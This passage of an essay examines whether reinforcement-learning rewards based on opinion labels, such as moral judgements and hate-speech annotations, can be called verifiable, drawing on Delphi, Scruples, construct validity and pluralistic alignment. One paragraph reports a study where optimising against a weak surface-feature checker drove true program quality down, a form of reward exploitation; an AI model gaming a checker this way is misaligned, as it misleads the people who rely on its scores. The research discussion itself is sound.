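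Their last objection is that a system that outputs moral judgements is prescribing, whatever its makers intend. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) make this objection in the peer-reviewed version, *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, where they also accept that a representative collection of judgements might help to describe a population's views, if researchers justified it against established methods such as surveys.

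Jiang and colleagues reply that the World Values Survey has reported people's moral views since 1981 without endorsing them, and that Delphi's outputs can be read the same way. They say that treating common opinions as binding "requires additional arguments", which they do not offer. They also reject the objection that conflicting judgements can't produce a consistent ethics. Moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and revise both judgements and principles until they fit together, a method called reflective equilibrium.

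The survey comparison shows that collecting moral opinions isn't the same as prescribing them. It is less convincing as a defence of Delphi's answers, because a survey reports a percentage, a country and a year, whereas Delphi just answers "it's wrong", which visitors to its website had little reason to read as a statistic. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, the Allen Institute for AI initially billed Delphi as a "moral machine", added a disclaimer within days, and later made visitors tick three boxes before asking anything.

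Jiang and colleagues mention that someone who believes in objective moral truth could compare crowd judgements to guesses at the number of marbles in a jar, though they take no position themselves. But averaging corrects errors only if they fall on both sides of the truth, so it wouldn't remove a prejudice that most people share.

Jiang and colleagues used the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as their standard when they tested Delphi for bias, and did not ask whether most crowdworkers would agree with it. They combined 38 rights from the declaration with 213 social identities, and counted any output that denied a group a right as bias. This happened in 1.3 per cent of cases, and in 0.2 per cent when the statement said that people "should have" the right. Both sides therefore accept that the moral claim doesn't automatically follow from the population claim, but they disagree about whether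 a machine can state moral judgements without appearing to make the moral claim.

### What do the labels measure?

The population claim also assumes that a label measures the opinion the developer has in mind. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) defines construct validity as how well a measurement corresponds to the quality it is supposed to measure. Reliability is whether the measurement gives stable results. If annotators consistently mistake rudeness for hate, their labels are reliable but not valid.

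The term "construct validity" comes from psychology. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) discusses how to validate tests of qualities that no single outcome defines. It contrasts this with a more familiar kind of study, in which an investigator who wants to predict some criterion measures it independently and calculates how well the test correlates with it. Measuring a model's accuracy against labels is a study of this familiar kind, with the label as the criterion. A high score shows that the model predicts the labels, but not that the labels measure hatefulness.

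Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, apply construct validity to computer systems. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists several of the components they distinguish, which suggest questions about a set of "hateful" labels:

- Content validity. Do the instructions cover irony and coded insults as well as slurs?
- Convergent validity. Do the labels correlate with other measures of hatefulness, such as complaints from the people a comment targets?
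- Discriminant validity. Do the labels also vary with something else, such as bad language or the annotator's politics?
- Predictive validity. Do the labels predict related outcomes, such as whether targeted users leave the website?
- Hypothesis validity. Do the labels support what researchers already know about hate speech?

Delphi's material has problems with discriminant validity because it mixes moral judgments with other kinds. It includes the judgment that drinking soy milk with a soy allergy is "bad", but Talat and colleagues point out that this is a matter of health rather than morals. They add that "should I do my homework?" can be a question about wishes, goals or rules, and only the question about rules might be ethical.

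*Scruples* shows how recoding can change what a label means. Commenters on the forum write "NTA", short for "not the a-hole", and Lourie and colleagues record this as a judgement that the other person is wrong. In one anecdote, the poster shuts the door on a salesperson, and all seven judgements are recorded as blaming the salesperson. The recoding follows the forum's system, which has a separate code for "nobody is wrong", but some commenters may have meant only that the poster did nothing wrong.

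Preferences are harder still to interpret. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (Yao, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gathered value surveys and answers to everyday dilemmas from more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. It warns that people may prefer a reply because it is more fluent or helpful rather than because of its values, and that people with different priorities can give similar answers.

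Researchers can study most of these questions with data, but content validity is partly a question of values, because people disagree about what "hateful" should cover.

### Resolvable and subjective uncertainty

Majumdar (2026), in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, asks how much of the right answer a prompt determines. Let H(Y) be the entropy of the answer Y, which measures in bits how uncertain it is before anyone sees the prompt. Let I(X; Y) be the number of those bits that the prompt X removes. The reliability ceiling is

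R* = I(X; Y) / H(Y)

and Majumdar divides the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

1 − R* = resolvable gap + subjective gap

More information, such as a missing document or a user's stated preferences, could close the resolvable gap but not the subjective gap, where the right answer depends on judgements with no fixed value.

Suppose that half of all votes in a dataset are "hateful", so that H(Y) is 1 bit. When annotators see a comment alone, they split 60–40 one way or the other, which leaves 0.97 bits of uncertainty about a randomly drawn vote. When they also see the message it replies to, they split 80–20, which leaves 0.72 bits. If the remaining disagreement comes entirely from values, the uncertainty divides as follows:

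| Part of the uncertainty | Share |
|---|---|
| Removed by the comment (R*) | 3% |
| Resolvable by adding the earlier message | 25% |
| Subjective | 72% |

Majumdar proves that no model of any size can exceed the ceiling, and that extra context can raise it by at most the resolvable gap. The ceiling measures information rather than accuracy, so with R* at 3 per cent, a model that always gives the majority answer still matches 60 per cent of votes.

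The division gives three types of task. Arithmetic and formal proofs are fully verifiable because neither gap exists. Factual questions and medical diagnosis are ideally verifiable, since enough information would settle the answer. Creative writing and open-ended advice are unverifiable because they have a subjective gap. Majumdar also proves that two runs of a benchmark won't correlate perfectly when a task allows several answers and the benchmark scores models against one reference drawn at random.

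The mathematics can't tell a developer which disagreements are subjective, because Majumdar makes that part of the definition. The classification also depends on what the developer chooses as Y. Applied to the six-to-four comment, Majumdar's definitions seem to give these results:

| What the model must state | What would settle it | Type of task |
|---|---|---|
| How one named annotator voted | That annotator's record | Ideally verifiable |
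| What share of the ten voted "hateful" | A count of the votes | Ideally verifiable |
| Whether the comment breaks a given rule | The rule, the context and an authorized ruling | Ideally verifiable if the rule is clear |
| Whether the comment is hateful | Nothing that all sides accept | Unverifiable |

### Asking what most people would say

A developer can use this to turn a subjective task into a resolvable one, for example by replacing "Is this comment hateful?" with "Would most US adults call this comment hateful?" This removes what Majumdar calls the subjective gap, because a good enough survey can settle the new question if the developer also fixes its wording and date.

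Majority labels are less reliable when opinion is nearly even. If 51 per cent of adults would say yes, about a quarter of random samples of 1,000 people would show a majority for no. Asking for the percentage who would say yes, rather than the majority answer, avoids this problem.

More seriously, the model no longer answers the original question. Someone who asks whether a comment is hateful may want reasons, or may already know that their view is unpopular. An answer about "most adults" also hides the views of the people a comment targets, as any single figure for a mixed population can. If a religion's members make up 2 per cent of adults, their unanimous view can move the total by at most two percentage points.

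Yao and colleagues found that questionnaires about abstract values only weakly predicted what people prioritized in concrete situations. Predicting people's answers from their general values might therefore save developers money, but it works poorly as a substitute for asking about each case. People's answers also go out of date. Talat and colleagues point out that a model that predicts them can at best reproduce the views a particular population held when the data was collected.

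The reward verifies only answers to the question in the training prompt. If a developer trains a model on "what would most US adults say?" and then lets users ask "is this hateful?", the model may give the same answer to both, and users will reasonably take that answer as a judgment of the content rather than a prediction of public opinion.

### Competing definitions

People who call a reward verifiable, or refuse to, seem to hold at least five views about what the word requires. Each one allows a different reward for the six-to-four comment:

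| What "verifiable" requires | Reward it allows |
|---|---|
| A determinate answer | None for "hateful" or "not hateful" |
| Agreement with a reference | 1 for "hateful", 0 for "not hateful" |
| A forecast that votes can test | A Brier score for the stated share of "hateful" votes, best on average at 60% |
| Compliance with an adopted policy | 1 for the ruling that the website's rules require, whatever the ten annotators thought |
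| Coverage of defensible answers | Half for explaining why people find the comment hateful, half for explaining why others don't |

### Only determinate answers

Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Proof-Carrying Cognition*, set a strict standard. A verifier must track the truth, take much less work to run than writing an answer, and stay accurate even when a model is trained to exploit it. They argue that such verifiers exist only for formal domains, such as proof checking, running code and the rules of games, and that human raters and model judges fail when a model is trained hard enough against them.

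One demonstration generated up to 2,048 short programs for each task and kept the one that a checker scored highest. When the checker ran the programs, the chosen program's true score rose to 0.83 out of 1. When the checker was a simple model that used surface features, the true score peaked at about 512 candidates and fell to 0.10 at 2,048.

In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar standard to mathematics. Their model samples several answers to each problem, and the most common answer earns a positive reward only if the proof checker Lean confirms it. They reject rewarding the majority answer alone because that treats agreement as correctness.

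This position keeps "verifiable" from being overstated, but it excludes more than its argument supports. Reddy and Karmakar's demonstration concerns a checker that estimates quality, and a policy can't exploit a string comparison with a stored vote in that way. They also propose rewarding forecasts that later observations settle. A new poll is an observation, so by their reasoning a forecast of its result should qualify.

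### Agreement with a reference

*R1-Omni* describes RLVR as a method for objectively verifiable tasks, but uses annotators' impressions of emotion as the answer key. The best argument for calling such a task verifiable is that anyone with the key can recompute the score and get the same result. Schools and professional bodies also mark many exams against reference answers chosen by a committee, and few people call those marks meaningless.

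But if a developer filled the answer key by tossing a coin for each comment, the program would still compute the same score every time. The reward would count as verifiable under this definition, even though the labels would contain no information about the comments. An examination mark is informative because people have separate reasons to trust the committee. Agreement with a reference supports only the claim that the answer matches the reference.

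### Forecasts but not verdicts

Another view is that predictions of opinion are verifiable but moral verdicts are not. Jiang and colleagues come close to this view in their reply to their critics, as do Lourie and colleagues in choosing to predict how judgements divide. The argument is that how people vote is a fact, so a prediction of it can be tested. If a model forecasts that 60 per cent of a population will call a comment hateful, a fresh sample can prove the forecast wrong.

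This fits distributional pluralism, one of the aims that *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) sets out for models that serve people with different values. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a target population does. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) names OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA as widely used tests of this.

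The position supports the population claim well, but it doesn't settle whether a website should remove the comment. Critics can also object that people will treat a forecast as advice, as they did with Delphi. Stating the percentage and the population in the answer reduces that risk, but someone may still follow the majority simply because it is the majority.

### Compliance with an adopted policy

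A website can instead ask whether a comment breaks its rules. The answer's authority then comes from how the website adopted the rules rather than how many annotators agree. This addresses some of Talat and colleagues' objections, because a user can read the rule, dispute how the website applied it and hold the website responsible.

*Whose Alignment?* (2026) treats differences between organizations' policies as a case of steerable pluralism, Sorensen and colleagues' term for when a model faithfully adopts a specified perspective. It adds that the model should apply the policy rather than imitate its results. In one domain it studied, models had similar accuracy but differed widely in how well their decision process followed the organization's.

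Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir (2022) make a similar point about Delphi in *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* A deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules, and a utilitarian, who judges them by their consequences, would both call killing four people worse than killing one. They may still disagree about whether killing one person to save four is acceptable. A model's agreement with the first judgment therefore can't show which theory it has learned. Similarly, a reward for correct rulings can show that a moderation model reaches the results the policy requires, but not that it does so by applying the policy.

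The policy may also be vague, so the key needs an answer such as "needs review" for cases the rules don't settle. Even a clear policy may be unjust. Calling it legitimate requires a political argument about who adopted it and whether the people it affects had a say. A reward for compliance can support the statement "this comment breaks the website's rules", but the moral claim needs that argument too.

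### Several defensible answers

Under Overton pluralism, a model presents every reasonable answer to a question, either as a set or combined in a single reply. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of views a society considers acceptable. Sorensen and colleagues, who proposed the concept, argue that if a model gives only one of several reasonable answers, its choice may be arbitrary or biased. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) puts this into practice by training a single small model to present several perspectives, whereas an earlier system combined the output of several models.

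An answer that explains both sides is probably more useful than a label or a percentage to someone trying to understand the dispute over the comment. A program or a model judge can check whether the explanation includes the listed points, but people must first decide which views belong on the list. Someone who considers the joke plainly hateful may object to including a defence of it. Listing both sides also doesn't show how much support each side has, since the same answer would earn full reward whether annotators split six to four or nine to one. Like a forecast, the explanation leaves the website to decide what to do about the comment.

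### What a developer would have to state

None of these definitions makes "verifiable" informative without further detail. A developer who uses the word for a reward built on opinion labels would have to state at least six things. For the six-to-four comment, the entries might read:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Question asked | "Is this comment hateful?", shown without the article or earlier replies |
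| Population | Ten paid annotators living in the United States, recruited through a labelling platform |
| Date | March 2026 |
| Agreement | Six "hateful", four "not hateful" |
| Aggregation rule | Majority label, with ties discarded |
| Claim the reward supports | The model predicts this panel's majority label |

The population entry should describe who is missing as well as who took part. Yao and colleagues' estimates of a community's values shifted when they restricted their samples to particular subgroups. A panel of ten US residents may include no one from the religion that the comment mocks, and a reader can't tell this if the entry gives only the country.

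Developers should report the level of agreement together with the aggregation rule, because readers can't tell from the vote counts alone whether the policy was trained on the majority label, a randomly drawn vote or the full distribution. For a whole dataset, developers could publish the individual votes and a chance-corrected measure of agreement such as Krippendorff's alpha.

The claim determines what evidence could count against it. If the developer claims to predict the panel's majority label, the panel's votes on new comments can refute the claim. Extending that claim to US adults requires a representative sample of them. If the developer claims that the model applies the website's rules, the evidence is a ruling by whoever has authority to interpret them and tests of whether the model's verdicts change when the rules do. If the developer claims that the comment really is hateful, they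 have to give reasons and answer the four annotators who disagreed.
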